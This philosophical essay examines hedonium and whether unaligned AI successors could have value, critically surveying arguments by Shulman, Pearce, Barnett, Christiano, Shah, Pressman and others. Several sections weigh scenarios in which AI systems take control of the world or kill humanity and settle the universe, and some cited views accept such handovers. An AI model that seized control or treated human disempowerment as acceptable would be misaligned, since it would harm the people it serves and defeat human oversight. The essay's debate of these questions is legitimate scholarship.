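Carl Shulman set out the arithmetic in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*. Life on Earth uses a tiny fraction of the Sun's output, and animal nervous systems use less still. Very efficient computers could run the same nervous systems on far less energy, and anyone who wanted only pleasure could then strip the programs down to whatever features produce it. If a civilisation that settled the galaxy spent more than a trivial share of its resources in this way, or on dolorium, hedonium's painful opposite, the feelings of all the humans and animals in the galaxy would hardly affect the total. A hedonist could estimate that total as

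net pleasure ≈ (energy spent on hedonium × H) − (energy spent on dolorium × D)

where H is the number of units of pleasure that hedonium yields per joule, and D is the number of units of pain that dolorium yields per joule.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on H. Suppose a power station supplies a million watts to computers that run conscious minds. A rich social mind, with memories, friends and a detailed world to live in, uses 100 watts and enjoys 10 units of pleasure an hour. A minimal mind, which feels simple bliss and does nothing else, enjoys 5 units an hour. Nobody knows how much power a minimal mind would need, so the table uses two possible values.

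| Use of the million watts | Watts per mind | Number of minds | Pleasure per mind per hour | Total pleasure per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich social minds | 100 | 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 |
| Minimal minds, if bliss is cheap | 1 | 1,000,000 | 5 | 5,000,000 |
| Minimal minds, if bliss is costly | 80 | 12,500 | 5 | 62,500 |

If bliss takes little energy, the minimal minds produce fifty times as much pleasure as the social ones, although each is only half as happy. If bliss requires a memory, a sense of self and much of the other machinery of a human mind, the social minds produce more. The totals are equal when a minimal mind needs 50 watts. The hedonist's preference for simple minds therefore depends on a guess about engineering, and she would choose the society if a minimal mind needed more power than that.

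A hedonist who accepts this guess would value a universe of rich social minds at only 0.02, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. If minimal minds were a million times as efficient as rich ones at producing bliss, she would value it at one millionth.

Someone who disagrees might say that a pleasure shared with friends is worth more than an equal pleasure felt alone. In the example, she would have to value the shared pleasure more than fifty times as much to prefer the social minds. The real ratio could be far higher, so any fixed bonus for shared pleasure might be too small. She would have a stronger objection if she thought that bliss outside a life is worth nothing, or that its total value has a limit, however much of it there is.

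Shulman assumes by default that H equals D, meaning that a unit of energy can produce as much pleasure as pain. Pleasure and pain presumably have the same requirements for reflection, memory or links to decision-making. A hedonist could then welcome the settlement of space as long as future agents made moderately more hedonium than dolorium, which even fairly weak benevolence might ensure. The blogger Gwern objected in the comments that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that stimulating a nerve easily produces pain, while pleasure is hard to produce. If pleasant states are more orderly, they should take more energy to create and maintain. Shulman answered that evolution linked pain to bodily damage, which is disorderly and easy to detect at one spot, and that designers of artificial minds needn't do the same.

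Simon Knutsson (2017) doubts that the two sides are arguing about a clear question. He points out that nobody could say whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient without first knowing what a unit of either is. One proposal is to count just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in pleasure that a subject can detect. But a machine might register an enormous number of these without seeming to feel anything very strongly. Knutsson adds that Shulman's comparison leaves out the cost of building the hardware, and that dolorium might be cheaper to build.

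His complaint weakens the claim that H equals D more than it weakens the preference for hedonium over ordinary lives, because a hedonist can choose between two ways of producing pleasure without an exchange rate between pleasure and pain. She still needs a way to tell that one mind has 5 units of pleasure and another has 10, and no accepted method exists for minds very unlike ours.

### A survey of the best and worst moments

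Hedonium looks more attractive if pleasure can be far more intense than anything people feel in an ordinary week. In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) propose that the most intense pleasures and pains humans can feel are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest. ("Valence" is how good or bad an experience feels.) They tested the idea in 2019 with a small survey on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for paid tasks. Respondents described the most pleasurable and most painful experiences they could remember, rated these and the second most intense ones from 0 to 10, and estimated how many times more intense the first was than the second.

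The researchers removed 13 of the 110 respondents as likely bots or not serious. They also dropped unclear and inconsistent answers, which left 77 usable ratios for pleasure and 77 for pain. The median ratio was 2 in both cases, so about half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. At least three quarters gave a ratio of 1.5 or more. If each step down from the best experience halved the intensity, six or seven steps would reduce it to about a hundredth.

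The 0 to 10 ratings usually implied smaller differences than respondents' verbal comparisons did. A respondent might rate two pleasures 10 and 8, which implies a ratio of 1.25, but say that one was twice as intense as the other. On the pleasure questions, this was true of 88% of those with usable answers. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suspect that people squeeze their strongest feelings into the last point or two of the scale. They also simulated people with different ranges of experience, and the answers fitted a distribution with many extreme values better than a bell curve.

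This evidence is weak, and the researchers call their support for the hypothesis tentative. People may exaggerate, or be bad at putting numbers on feelings they had years ago. The survey didn't ask about mild experiences, so the hundredfold range is extrapolated from the top two. The Qualia Research Institute, where Gómez-Emilsson works, paid for the survey and gave it ethical approval. However, the researchers left out several replies with ratios of 100 or more, which would have favoured their hypothesis.

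Even a much better survey wouldn't settle how efficient hedonium could be. As Knutsson points out, a hedonist wants the largest total of pleasure, and many mild pleasures might provide it with fewer resources than a few intense ones. The range of intensity matters to her mainly if intense pleasure takes few extra resources. If an ecstatic hour takes a brain hardly more energy than a dull one, then pleasure per joule already varies enormously within a single brain, and designers could improve greatly on the average. Some philosophers deny that such improvement is possible. Magnus Vinding, writing for the Center for Reducing Suffering, cites Epicurean views on which pleasure reaches its limit when pain is completely absent, so a contented person already has as much as hedonium could offer.

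### Life in the experience machine

The best-known objection to the claim that only feelings matter is Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives its users whatever experiences they choose and makes them believe those experiences are real. If only feelings mattered, you should get in for life whenever it would make you happier and harm nobody else. Most people recoil at the idea, and the usual explanation is that they want to actually write a book or make a friend, not just feel as if they had.

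In a 2025 interview with Ludwig Raal, *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, Pearce gave a hedonist's answer. He finds it repugnant to enter the experience machine while other people need help, but he sees nothing wrong with it once nobody does, and says he would love to enter one in his old age. So some of the aversion to the machine may come from concern for the people left outside.

He also suspects that people defend whatever they are used to. To challenge those who see value in suffering, he imagines humans meeting aliens who have abolished it and asks whether we would urge them to bring it back. A hedonist could similarly ask whether we should drag people out of the machine if they have lived happily inside it since birth. Many who would refuse to get in might hesitate to do that. Attachment to one's present life can explain this difference, but it can hardly explain the whole objection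 to the machine, because plenty of people would also feel sorry for those living contentedly inside it.

Hedonium is easier for a hedonist to defend than the experience machine in one respect, because it involves no false beliefs. Someone in the machine may wrongly believe that she has written a book, but nobody in a galaxy of simple bliss believes this. The objection that no book has been written still applies.

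### Knowledge, friendship and agency

Objective list theorists can agree that bliss is good, but they think other things are good too. Suppose two women get equal pleasure from their friendships all their lives, but one has friends who secretly despise her. An objective list theorist who counts real friendship as a good says the other woman has the better life. A hedonist has to say the two lives are equally good and explain why they don't seem so.

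She usually explains it by saying that false friends tend to make people unhappy sooner or later, so we have learned to dread them even in an example where they do no harm. Pearce makes a related point about meaning. He told Raal that severe depression drains the meaning from work and love, and that the more intensely pleasurable an experience is, the more meaningful it seems. On this account, hedonium would feel supremely meaningful. But the evidence from depression shows only that friendship does people little good when they can't enjoy it. Friendship could still add something besides pleasure when they can.

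Pearce is closer to the critics on agency. An intelligent mind has to respond differently to good and bad news, and a mind in constant, uniform bliss can't, so hedonium couldn't think critically or look after itself. A strict hedonist can accept this, because she values agency only as a means and could leave hedonium's maintenance to unfeeling machines.

Pearce also considers people's feeling that if their bodies became utilitronium, the resulting bliss wouldn't be theirs. He replies that nobody complains that she lost her sense of identity during an orgasm, or that it went on too long. That is true of an episode after which people go back to their plans and memories, but it doesn't follow that they would give those up for a longer one.

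### Minds that are cheaper to run alone

An essay on the EA Forum, *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future*, considers how much computing power simulated people would need. Writers who describe a future full of simulated people usually picture them together, making friends and works of art. The essay compares this with the online game World of Warcraft, which slows down when many players gather in one place because each player's computer must keep track of all the others. Simulated people who knew one another would similarly need some model of one another's minds. If each of a thousand people modelled everyone else, that would take 999,000 models, whereas a thousand Robinson Crusoes on separate islands would need to model only trees and rocks.

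Real communities need fewer resources than this, since nobody knows everyone. But even if the Crusoes were somewhat less happy, so many more of them might be run that a hedonist would have to prefer the islands. Dropping the island and repeating one moment could take even fewer resources. The essay's example is a man whose girlfriend has just accepted his proposal, with that moment run in a loop and the courtship left out. A butterfly's delight in a marigold, copied endlessly, might need the fewest resources of all.

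Some hedonists reply that this will never happen. Perhaps only conscious beings can feel pleasure, and only beings with beliefs, plans and a sense of their own past can be conscious. Then even the pleasure that takes the fewest resources to produce would require something like a life. The essay gives a good answer, using the example of someone who says that only national income matters because it always rises and falls with welfare. If she admits that she would stop caring about income wherever it did not track welfare, then income was never what she cared about. Similarly, a hedonist who is relieved to hear that bliss requires a life seems to care about lives.

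She could say instead that pleasure counts only when it is part of a life. That removes the butterflies, but she would need a reason why being part of a life matters, and that reason might be a second basic good. The restriction might also exclude the pleasures of some animals. Or she could accept the islands and the loops as the best use of the universe. That position is consistent, but she could not then describe her ideal future as trillions of happy people.

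### Whether a second copy adds anything

The most efficient way to make hedonium is probably to find the experience with the most pleasure per joule and copy it. Copying is pointless if a perfect copy of an experience adds nothing to the original. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences (Duplication) or share one (Unification), and he defends Duplication.

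Bostrom argues that if Unification were true, there would be no hedonistic objection to copying a brain in agony, since the copy would add no suffering. He also thinks it quite likely that space is infinite, in which case chance will produce every possible state of a human brain somewhere. On Unification, nobody could then create any pain or pleasure, because each experience would exist already. In a universe without all those states, Unification implies that your brain might begin to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first entered a state that no other brain had ever been in, and stop two minutes later.

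Bostrom found only one published defender of Unification, Arnold Zuboff, who argued that all conscious life belongs to a single person. In Zuboff's thought experiment, surgeons swap two identical brains piece by piece across an operating table until each lies where the other was. Because you never seem to move, he concludes that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there were two matching experiences throughout, one on each side.

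His arguments seem strong, but they only address how many experiences exist. A critic could agree that there are two and still hold that the second bliss is worth less than the first, just as a second copy of a novel adds little to a library. She then has to decide whether a second agony also counts for less, though people don't usually think of it as redundant. She also faces a version of the argument from infinite space, since a blissful state in a distant galaxy would take away the value of the same state here. And if she is right, a hedonist could easily avoid the problem by making each blissful mind very slightly different.

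Copies of an experience are hard to count. Bostrom imagines a conscious program running on a computer with copper wires. Someone splits every wire and component lengthwise with a thin insulating sheet, turning one complete circuit into two. He argues that one experience becomes two at this step, before anyone supplies more current. If so, an engineer of hedonium could double the pleasure without using more energy, and could repeat the process until the wires were too thin to work. Bostrom also argues that unreliable components can produce a fractional number of identical experiences. A hedonist who wants to maximise pleasure per joule would need to settle such questions first, because the answers could change H by a large factor.

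### Whether the bliss would belong to anyone

A thermostat has a target and can hit or miss it, yet few people think it enjoys the right temperature. The EA Forum post *Morally valuable post-human futures?* gives the more extreme example of an electrical switch with two positions, labelled "pleasure" and "pain". Nobody would want to fill a galaxy with such switches set to "pleasure". The post raises the concern that some forms of hedonium would be no better, and favours valuing experiences by how closely they resemble human ones.

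A hedonist can agree about the switch, because a label doesn't make anything feel good and matter that feels nothing isn't hedonium. But she will resist the appeal to human resemblance. A commenter on the post also resisted it, imagining aliens that enjoy friendship and sex but have no music, humour or romance. If those aliens judged value by resemblance to their own lives, they would dismiss some of the best things in ours. The author accepted this and said that nobody could show such aliens to be objectively wrong.

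The builders would need a way to know that they had made something that feels. When Raal asked Pearce whether a utilitronium shockwave could be sentient, Pearce said that we don't know what pure hedonium would be. A brain combines the activity of billions of cells into one experience, and philosophers call the question of how it does this the binding problem. Pearce thinks that matter containing only tiny, separate flickers of pleasure would be very different from matter organised into large, unified, blissful minds. He told William Joy, in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (2025), that digital computers can never achieve this unity, so no program, however complex, has pleasures or pains. He concedes that this is a minority view. If he is right, computing hardware of the kind Shulman described would contain no pleasure, and a hedonist would value a universe full of it no more than a universe of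 paperclips.

She therefore has a strong reason to find out which things can feel before she converts anything. She would lose little by waiting, because galaxies move out of reach slowly.

### Bliss far away, and a rich civilisation at home

Pearce has proposed a way for hedonists and their critics to share the universe. A shockwave would turn everything outside the region where people or their descendants live into utilitronium. Inside that region, a complex civilisation would continue, with its inhabitants redesigned for lifelong happiness. He suggests that if human feeling now ranges from −10 to +10, theirs might range from +70 to +100, so they could still have better and worse days, and their minds would still work.

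In forum posts collected as *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), Pearce presented this as a possible agreement among three kinds of utilitarian. Classical utilitarians would get vast amounts of hedonium. Negative utilitarians wouldn't object as long as nothing suffered anywhere. Most preference utilitarians wouldn't care what happened to lifeless matter far away. Pearce thinks that someone who heard today that a rock on the far side of the moon was about to become utilitronium would probably shrug.

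Classical utilitarians would give up very little. If the home region were one whole galaxy out of twenty billion, they would lose at most one twenty-billionth of the possible pleasure, and the happiness of the people living there would make the loss somewhat smaller. Pearce told Raal that the result could be "arbitrarily close" to the classical maximum.

What the others give up depends on why they object to hedonium. A woman who wants her descendants to flourish, and has no wishes about the rest of space, loses almost nothing. The same is true of someone who thinks the value of the future can't exceed some ceiling, if one galaxy of rich lives would come close to it. But someone who thinks that bliss without a life is worthless, and that twice as many flourishing societies would be twice as good, gets only one galaxy out of twenty billion. In her view, the agreement wastes all the others,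 where she had hoped people would live. A more equal division would suit her better, and a commenter on *Morally valuable post-human futures?* suggested one, in which some fraction of the matter goes to each structure that might turn out to have great value. This is a special case of trade between agents with different values.

The people at home would also depend on whoever controlled the shockwave to spare them. Their galaxy would produce more pleasure as hedonium, so a strict classical utilitarian would always have some reason to convert it too. In the same posts, Pearce wrote that if he thought a sudden leap to superintelligent software was likely, and didn't especially want to become utilitronium, he might regard AI researchers who are classical utilitarians as a severe existential risk.

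## The view that successors with other values could be just as good

Hedonists want successors to share at least one of our values, a concern for pleasure. Some writers on artificial intelligence ask for less, and think successors might use the universe well even if nobody managed to give them any particular value. A few think successors are good whatever they want. Others think only that the AI systems we are likely to build would be good enough, even if they were "unaligned", meaning that they didn't share human preferences. Still others think some unaligned systems would be good and others terrible, and that we should learn to tell them apart. If a universe of paperclips is worthless, a paperclip maximiser is a counterexample to the view that all successors are good, but it counts against the view about likely systems only if people are likely to build one.

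### Pride in our offspring

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 of a "postbiological" world in which our "artificial progeny" would have usurped the human race, and he welcomed the prospect. In *Robot* (1999), he called intelligent machines the children of our minds. But he also expected these children to learn our skills and "share our goals and values". So he was predicting that our successors would want roughly what we do, not claiming that it makes no difference what they want.

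The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of the field in which machines learn from rewards, gave a different argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025). He says that no government or organisation acts for humanity as a whole, and that people don't agree on how to run the world. He also says that researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that control will inevitably pass to AI or to AI-augmented humans.

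Even if every step of this argument is correct, it shows only that there will be a handover, and Sutton agrees that some handovers would go badly. He is hopeful because he sees the arrival of designed minds as one of the great stages of the universe, after stars, planets and life, and he says it is up to us whether to regard them as our offspring and be proud of them. Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and we would still worry about handing power to a generation of them. Calling the machines our offspring won't change what they do with the galaxies, even if it changes how we feel about them.

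Sutton also thinks humanity's record is poor, which makes him open to change. He doesn't think we're entitled to have the future go our way just because we were here first. Patel answered that someone in tsarist Russia could have badly wanted change and still asked what kind of revolution was on offer. Patel would give AI sound values, as parents raise children to be honest without choosing their careers. Sutton questioned whether any values are universal, but he wanted change to be voluntary. That is already a condition on what successors want, since a successor that took control by force wouldn't meet it.

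Some people defend the claim about all successors. One participant in an online discussion said that paperclip maximisers are "not really that bad", because human civilisation would at least have left a permanent mark. He added that the values of his descendants in a million years would probably seem about as ridiculous to him as paperclips. Another participant replied that a caveman would pity us for having no caves or campfires until he found out about houses, which do the same job better. Our descendants may likewise pursue love or beauty in ways we can't recognise. The first man thought that uploaded minds would differ from us far more than we differ from cavemen. He may be right, but that would only show that our descendants might waste the universe too.

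### Replacement by beings with better lives

The philosopher Derek Shiller's 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction once it can create artificial beings whose lives are much better than ours and make better use of resources. Shiller assumes we will be able to give artificial minds every morally important feature of our own, including consciousness and the capacity for love. He also assumes we could fairly easily leave out our cruelty, impossible desires and bodies that wear out.

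Shiller starts from the view, held by most people, that it is wrong to enrich ourselves by heating the planet for later generations. But a different climate policy would change who meets whom and which children they have, so most of the people who suffer from the heat would never have existed under that policy. If their lives are worth living, our choice of policy hasn't made them worse off. The wrong must then lie in choosing a future with less wellbeing over one with more. He thinks this makes it hard to deny that we should choose the better future when doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if the beings who enjoy it are artificial.

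He doesn't want anyone to force this on people or kill them. Each human generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last would have its artificial offspring for company. He also doesn't claim that people who keep having children do wrong. He answers the objection that lives without hardship would be shallow by saying that we could make artificial beings imperfect too, with obstacles to overcome. John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, adds a benefit for people alive today. He thinks our lives could mean more if human-like lives continue after we die, and artificial offspring could live them.

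Shiller's argument is weakest where it calls for human extinction. He considers only how to divide the resources of one planet. In a civilisation that spreads through space, humans could keep the Earth and leave almost everything else to artificial beings. The loss to the total value would be as tiny as under Pearce's plan to spare a home region from the utilitronium shockwave, and many people would accept that loss so that humanity could survive.

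Shiller's successors are also carefully designed to be wise and caring, so his argument doesn't support AI whose values its makers failed to control. Neither does the proposal in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026). Nearly every past society has made terrible moral mistakes, and ours may be making some now, perhaps in ignoring the suffering of wild animals. The blogger would therefore leave most high-stakes decisions to AIs that change their values in response to moral argument. The AIs would first have to show that they weren't scheming, be good at philosophy, have stable preferences and prove themselves on smaller tasks such as running a company. Bentham's Bulldog says it would be extremely bad to give a misaligned AI control of the world.

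### Barnett's argument from impartiality

In 2024 Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, made a detailed case that unaligned AI might be good enough by the standards of total utilitarianism, on which the best future has the greatest sum of wellbeing. It goes roughly like this:

1. Utilitarianism is impartial about whose preferences are met. If AIs want different things from us and get them, that counts just as much as our getting what we want.
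2. So aligning AI with human preferences improves the far future, on this view, only if it leads to more beings who can benefit, or to better lives for them.
3. Humans aren't trying very hard to bring this about. They spend most of their money on themselves and their families.
4. AI systems that learn from human writing will share many human concepts of what is valuable, so they might care about creating happy lives as much as humans do, or more.
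5. The difference in value between a future with aligned AI and one with unaligned AI is therefore very uncertain, and may be near zero.

An agent can enjoy reaching a goal that looks arbitrary, and an impartial view counts that enjoyment. Barnett doesn't think a person's longing for a luxury watch is much nobler than an AI's longing for a paperclip, yet getting the watch can make the person happy. A civilisation of paperclip-making AIs might likewise contain a great deal of happiness if the AIs are conscious, which Barnett thinks is likely.

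He argues that humans do little to fill the universe with happy beings. Apart from having children, which is becoming less common, people seldom express a wish to add conscious creatures to the world. When they breed animals in vast numbers, they usually do so to eat them. Most would rather keep a forest wild than replace it with a data centre full of happy minds. If people stay in control, he expects that AI workers will be conscious only if conscious workers are cheaper or better at the job, and the same would be true if unaligned AIs were in charge.

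Barnett states his conclusion tentatively, and he doesn't think alignment work is pointless, because it would protect people alive today. The weakest step in his argument seems to be the one about human spending, because it describes what most people do with most of their money, and a few unusual people might matter more.

### What a small altruistic share could do

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that he thinks nearly all the value in the future will come from agents deliberately trying to create it. Computers running the best lives anyone can design could hold far more value than the same computers running minds that merely do useful work.

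Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary spending produces 1 unit of value per unit of resources, and that deliberate efforts to create good lives produce 1,000. A civilisation with 100 units of resources would then produce the following amounts of value:

| Share spent on creating good lives | Value from that share | Value from everything else | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 99 | 1,099 |
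| 0.1% | 100 | 99.9 | about 200 |
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The civilisation that spends 1% on good lives creates more than five times as much value as the one that spends 0.1%, though a visitor might hardly notice the difference. If spending on good lives created only twice as much value as ordinary spending, the totals would be 101 and about 100, and Barnett would be right that the difference hardly matters.

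Greenblatt also expects altruists to get a larger share of computing power than their share of wealth. If 90% of wealth belongs to people who compete for status, they may bid up the price of land on Earth or the prettiest stars, and leave most computing power to the other 10% at a low price. He expects thoughtful humans, after long reflection, to agree more with one another than with AIs whose training left them with odd and specific values. Even an AI that wanted to create good experiences might have a different idea of which are best, and so get only a hundredth as much value from each computer by his standards.

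Barnett answered that happiness counts the same whatever the motive behind it. If an AI uses vast resources to make itself ecstatic, a utilitarian should be as pleased as if another AI had done so as a gift. So selfish spending needn't be negligible. Greenblatt replied that selfish agents have little reason to create more agents, and that ten billion humans enjoying themselves are a very inefficient source of wellbeing. He also guessed that AIs would care about bringing about certain outcomes in the world, not about their own experiences. Barnett pointed out that unaligned AIs might be far more numerous than a small, rich human population, which would favour them on the total view.

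Greenblatt seems right that we can learn little from the average person's habits if deliberate efforts really are so much more productive. But it doesn't follow that humans would devote a larger share to such efforts than AIs would, and he said in the exchange that he wasn't trying to make the positive case for human control.

### Drawing values a second time

Another alignment researcher, Rohin Shah, gave a reason to expect humans to do better. Suppose that there are a million possible sets of values which use human moral concepts, that humanity holds a thousand of them in equal measure, and that yours is one of the thousand. An AI aligned with humanity as a whole would give your values a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI instead draws S sets of values at random from the million. The chance that yours is among them is S/1,000,000, and if it is, it gets a weight of 1/S. Its expected weight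 is therefore

(S/1,000,000) × (1/S) = 1/1,000,000

This is a thousand times smaller, no matter how many sets the AI draws. A utilitarian who knows that some humans are utilitarians has the same reason not to draw again.

Barnett asked whether Shah would say the same about the next generation of humans, whose values we don't know either, and pointed out that hardly anybody was a utilitarian five hundred years ago. He also doubted that an AI's values would be random. He argued that ancient peoples built pyramids because a pyramid is a simple shape that many civilisations might think of, and that "create lots of good experiences" may be a similarly simple idea. Shah thought that people become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, which an AI might lack. He was less worried about future humans because they will share much more of his background.

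The result of Shah's model depends mostly on the assumption that the AI's values are drawn at random. If the AI instead takes over humanity's whole mixture of values with probability r, and otherwise draws at random, the expected weight on your values is r/1,000 + (1 − r)/1,000,000. When r is one half, you lose about half of the weight you would have had with an aligned AI, rather than the 99.9% you lose when r is zero. Shah and Barnett may have been assuming different values of r. Barnett expected commercial pressure to make even unaligned AIs behave with great kindness. Shah replied that he might agree with Barnett if that were so, but that he would then say alignment had gone rather well.

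### Automated PepsiCo

Paul Christiano, who also works on AI alignment, rejected both the claim that we should be happy with whatever AI wants and the claim that no unaligned AI could be good. In a 2018 essay, he called an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it control of the world than take a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. This test is demanding, because if extinction is worth 0, the best feasible future 1, and a future with aligned AI 0.5, then handing control to a good successor has to be worth more than 0.45.

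Christiano thought that people who trust AI to turn out well are picturing children who will grow up to make some strange new kind of art among the stars. He wrote that it would be "just as realistic" to picture an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe doing some strange equivalent of maximising profit. After all, we build corporations too, and they do useful work. He didn't think either picture was accurate, but used the PepsiCo one to show how little the picture of children proves.

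*Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* distinguishes whether an AI can suffer, and so deserves our concern, from whether it has desirable preferences. The two are easy to confuse, but Christiano thinks the preferences matter far more in the long run. A conscious AI might be delighted to turn twenty billion galaxies into something lifeless, but its delight would have very little value compared with what those galaxies could have held, and an AI that felt nothing might fill them with flourishing people. Even if an AI happened to want some object that turned out to be conscious, he would expect little value to result, because nobody would be trying to make the objects' lives go well.

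Barnett sees much more value in satisfactions that nobody planned. Who is right depends partly on who lives in the future. If a few agents control a universe made mostly of other things, their preferences matter much more than their feelings. But one of Christiano's readers suggested that the future might be filled with artificial creatures that have messy, inconsistent wants and no single dominant goal. Those creatures would then make up much of the universe, so how their lives felt would matter a great deal.

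Christiano worried that compassion would lead people to confuse an AI that deserves sympathy with one that would be a good successor. He expected companies to be able to make AI systems that are extremely good at winning sympathy. An AI with aims like PepsiCo's might seem more human than humans do, and anyone who refused to hand it the universe would look like a monster. He accepted that people could also treat machines that do deserve sympathy terribly. He proposed finding out what each kind of AI is like, and behaving kindly while we aren't sure.

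### Handing the keys to a simulated civilisation

To show that at least some unaligned successors would be good, Christiano described a strange way to make one. We would simulate the Earth, repeatedly if necessary, until intelligent life evolved. Once its civilisation was almost as advanced as ours, we would show its members the real world and give them control of it. Because they would live in computers, they might think a thousand times as fast as we do, and no ecological disaster could harm them. They would also find it easier to align their own AI, because it wouldn't think much faster than they did.

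The golden rule drew him to this. He wants to help people who can never repay him, because he would want their help if they changed places, and he feels much the same about aliens. Suppose every civilisation faces a 10% risk of extinction from its own AI, and each avoids the risk by handing its world to a civilisation it has simulated. They would all swap worlds without any of them taking the risk.

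Selfish civilisations would spoil this arrangement by accepting a new world while keeping their old one. Christiano proposed testing the simulated people first and freeing them only if they would do the same for others. The testers might never need to simulate more than 100,000 people at once, since they could watch individuals and small groups make the decisions that matter. If only one civilisation in ten passed, finding a suitable one would take ten times the resources. We also have a selfish reason to take part, because we can't rule out that we are in such a simulation ourselves, and being generous may get us out.

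Christiano called the plan "completely insane" and had no hope of anyone carrying it out. But he thought that if one unaligned successor would be good, many others probably would be too, and some might be easier to make. He guessed that good unaligned successors might recover about a quarter of the expected value we would lose by failing to align AI, though more thought could move this estimate to zero or above 90%.

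One reader noticed a difficulty with the test. A civilisation that would hand its world to anybody is no better than a random choice, so we need one that checks whether its successors will check theirs, and so on. We can't fully simulate all of that, so we have to predict what aliens would do from partial evidence. *Time to think about ASI constitutions* objects that "niceness" here mostly means being willing to hand over control. This seems fair, because a civilisation could keep that bargain scrupulously and still treat its own animals, or its own poor, with great cruelty.

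### Whether a good successor is only a lucky copy

Another reader said that if we would trust the simulated people because they are nice, then they are aligned, and Christiano had only found a roundabout way to get an AI with our values. But Christiano calls an assistant aligned if it tries to do what its user wants, even if it makes mistakes, such as buying apples because it wrongly believes the user likes them. The simulated people aren't aligned in this sense because they have their own purposes and aren't trying to do what we want.

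The reader has a point, close to Yudkowsky's, that we can only judge a successor by our own standards. But meeting those standards may require only a broad similarity in values, such as wanting conscious beings to enjoy their lives, and that similarity needn't be luck. Parents in distant countries love their children, for example, because they share an evolutionary history. A simulated species would have gone through a similar history, and human writing might be a common source of values for us and AI. If a successor's values and ours have entirely unconnected origins, any match would be luck, and Yudkowsky's warning applies in full.

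A successor could be good without sharing our tastes at all. In the same discussion, someone distinguished directly good successors, who do things with our stars that we like, from indirectly good ones. Giving our stars to an indirectly good successor makes sense because agents elsewhere, who reason as we do, then give theirs to beings like us. The successor needs to share only our willingness to keep this bargain. The argument also assumes that such agents exist and that our choice is in some way linked to theirs, and these are large assumptions when a universe is at stake. Christiano was nevertheless weakly inclined to care more about successors of this kind.

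Even so, he strongly preferred to build aligned AI, because its owners could think for longer and still hand over control later, but couldn't take it back once they had handed it over. Waiting would put very few galaxies out of reach. Barnett rejected a similar argument from one of his readers, arguing that the option is valuable only if you think humans would use it well. This objection makes the option less valuable but not worthless, although the option would be worthless to a human civilisation that would never hand over control, whatever it learned.

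### A successor species or a paperclipper

John David Pressman, who builds AI agents, argued in 2025 that people who fear "doom" from AI are mixing up outcomes of very different value. In one, machines that grew out of human culture kill us and settle the universe. He calls this an atrocity, but values what they would do with the universe at 70% of what humans could have achieved. In another, a paperclip maximiser kills us and achieves nothing of value.

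He estimated how likely a worthwhile successor is by starting with the chances that AI successors would be conscious (80%), that they would exist as separate minds (90%) and that they would care about one another if they wanted to have fun (99%). He also estimated the chances that they would get bored (90%), wouldn't just tamper with their own rewards (80%) and would go on learning (90%). Multiplying these gives 46%, which he lowered to about a third because the list is incomplete. For a future of paperclips, he multiplied the chances of each quality being absent and got about 1 in 2.5 million.

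That last figure is far too low for what Pressman uses it to show. It is the chance that all six qualities are missing, and it assumes that each is missing independently of the others, though a single bad training method could remove several together. On Yudkowsky's view, the absence of just one quality, such as boredom, may ruin the future, and Pressman's own numbers give a 54% chance that at least one is absent.

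He then offers a choice between two buttons. The first carries a 15% chance of a disaster, such as nuclear war during a long pause in AI development, that kills 95% of people and permanently ends industrial civilisation. The second carries a 10% chance that AI kills everyone and then settles the universe. If a future in which humans settle the universe is worth 1, a permanent return to the Middle Ages can be counted as roughly 0, since it would leave the stars unused.

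- The first button is worth 0.85 × 1 = 0.85.
- The second is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97 if the AI is a successor species.
- The second is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 if the AI is a paperclip maximiser.

Pressman would press the second button for a successor species and the first if the alternative was a paperclip maximiser. But on these figures the second button is better either way, because 10% is less than 15%. If he would still switch, he must care about something besides the expected value of the far future, perhaps the people who would survive the nuclear war.

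### Loyalty to humanity and to people now alive

Many people would refuse to make such a calculation at all. Those now alive have a claim not to be killed, however well their killers would run the galaxies. Similarly, a family that would make better use of a widow's house than she does has no right to throw her out. This is a strong reason not to build an AI that might kill everyone, even for someone who agrees with Barnett about utilitarianism. But it concerns how successors come to power, not whether their future would be good. If machines inherited the universe long after the last human had died peacefully, they would have wronged nobody in this way.

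Others want humanity itself to continue. Shiller finds this attachment understandable but sees no weighty justification for it, and Barnett compares it to other kinds of prejudice in favour of one's own group. But people are loyal to many things they don't consider superior. The last speakers of a language may work hard to pass it on to their grandchildren without believing it is better than Spanish. Someone can likewise want there to be humans in a million years and admit that other beings might have lives just as good. Her loyalty gives her a reason to protect humanity, but not to think that a galaxy is worth more with humans in it. She will also have to decide how much her descendants can change before she stops thinking of them as hers.

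Concern for people alive today can also be a reason to build AI sooner. Barnett thinks that advanced AI could make them much richer and let them live much longer, and that many of them would die of ageing during a long delay. He relies on a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which the acceptable level of risk depends on how quickly extra money stops improving a life. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, the gains from AI could justify even a one-in-three risk of extinction. The acceptable risk is much lower if wellbeing has a ceiling. Suppose wellbeing equals a constant minus 1/c, where c is a person's consumption. Raising c from 1 to 10 adds 0.9, and raising it from 10 to infinity adds only 0.1 more, so almost no amount of wealth would justify a large risk of death.

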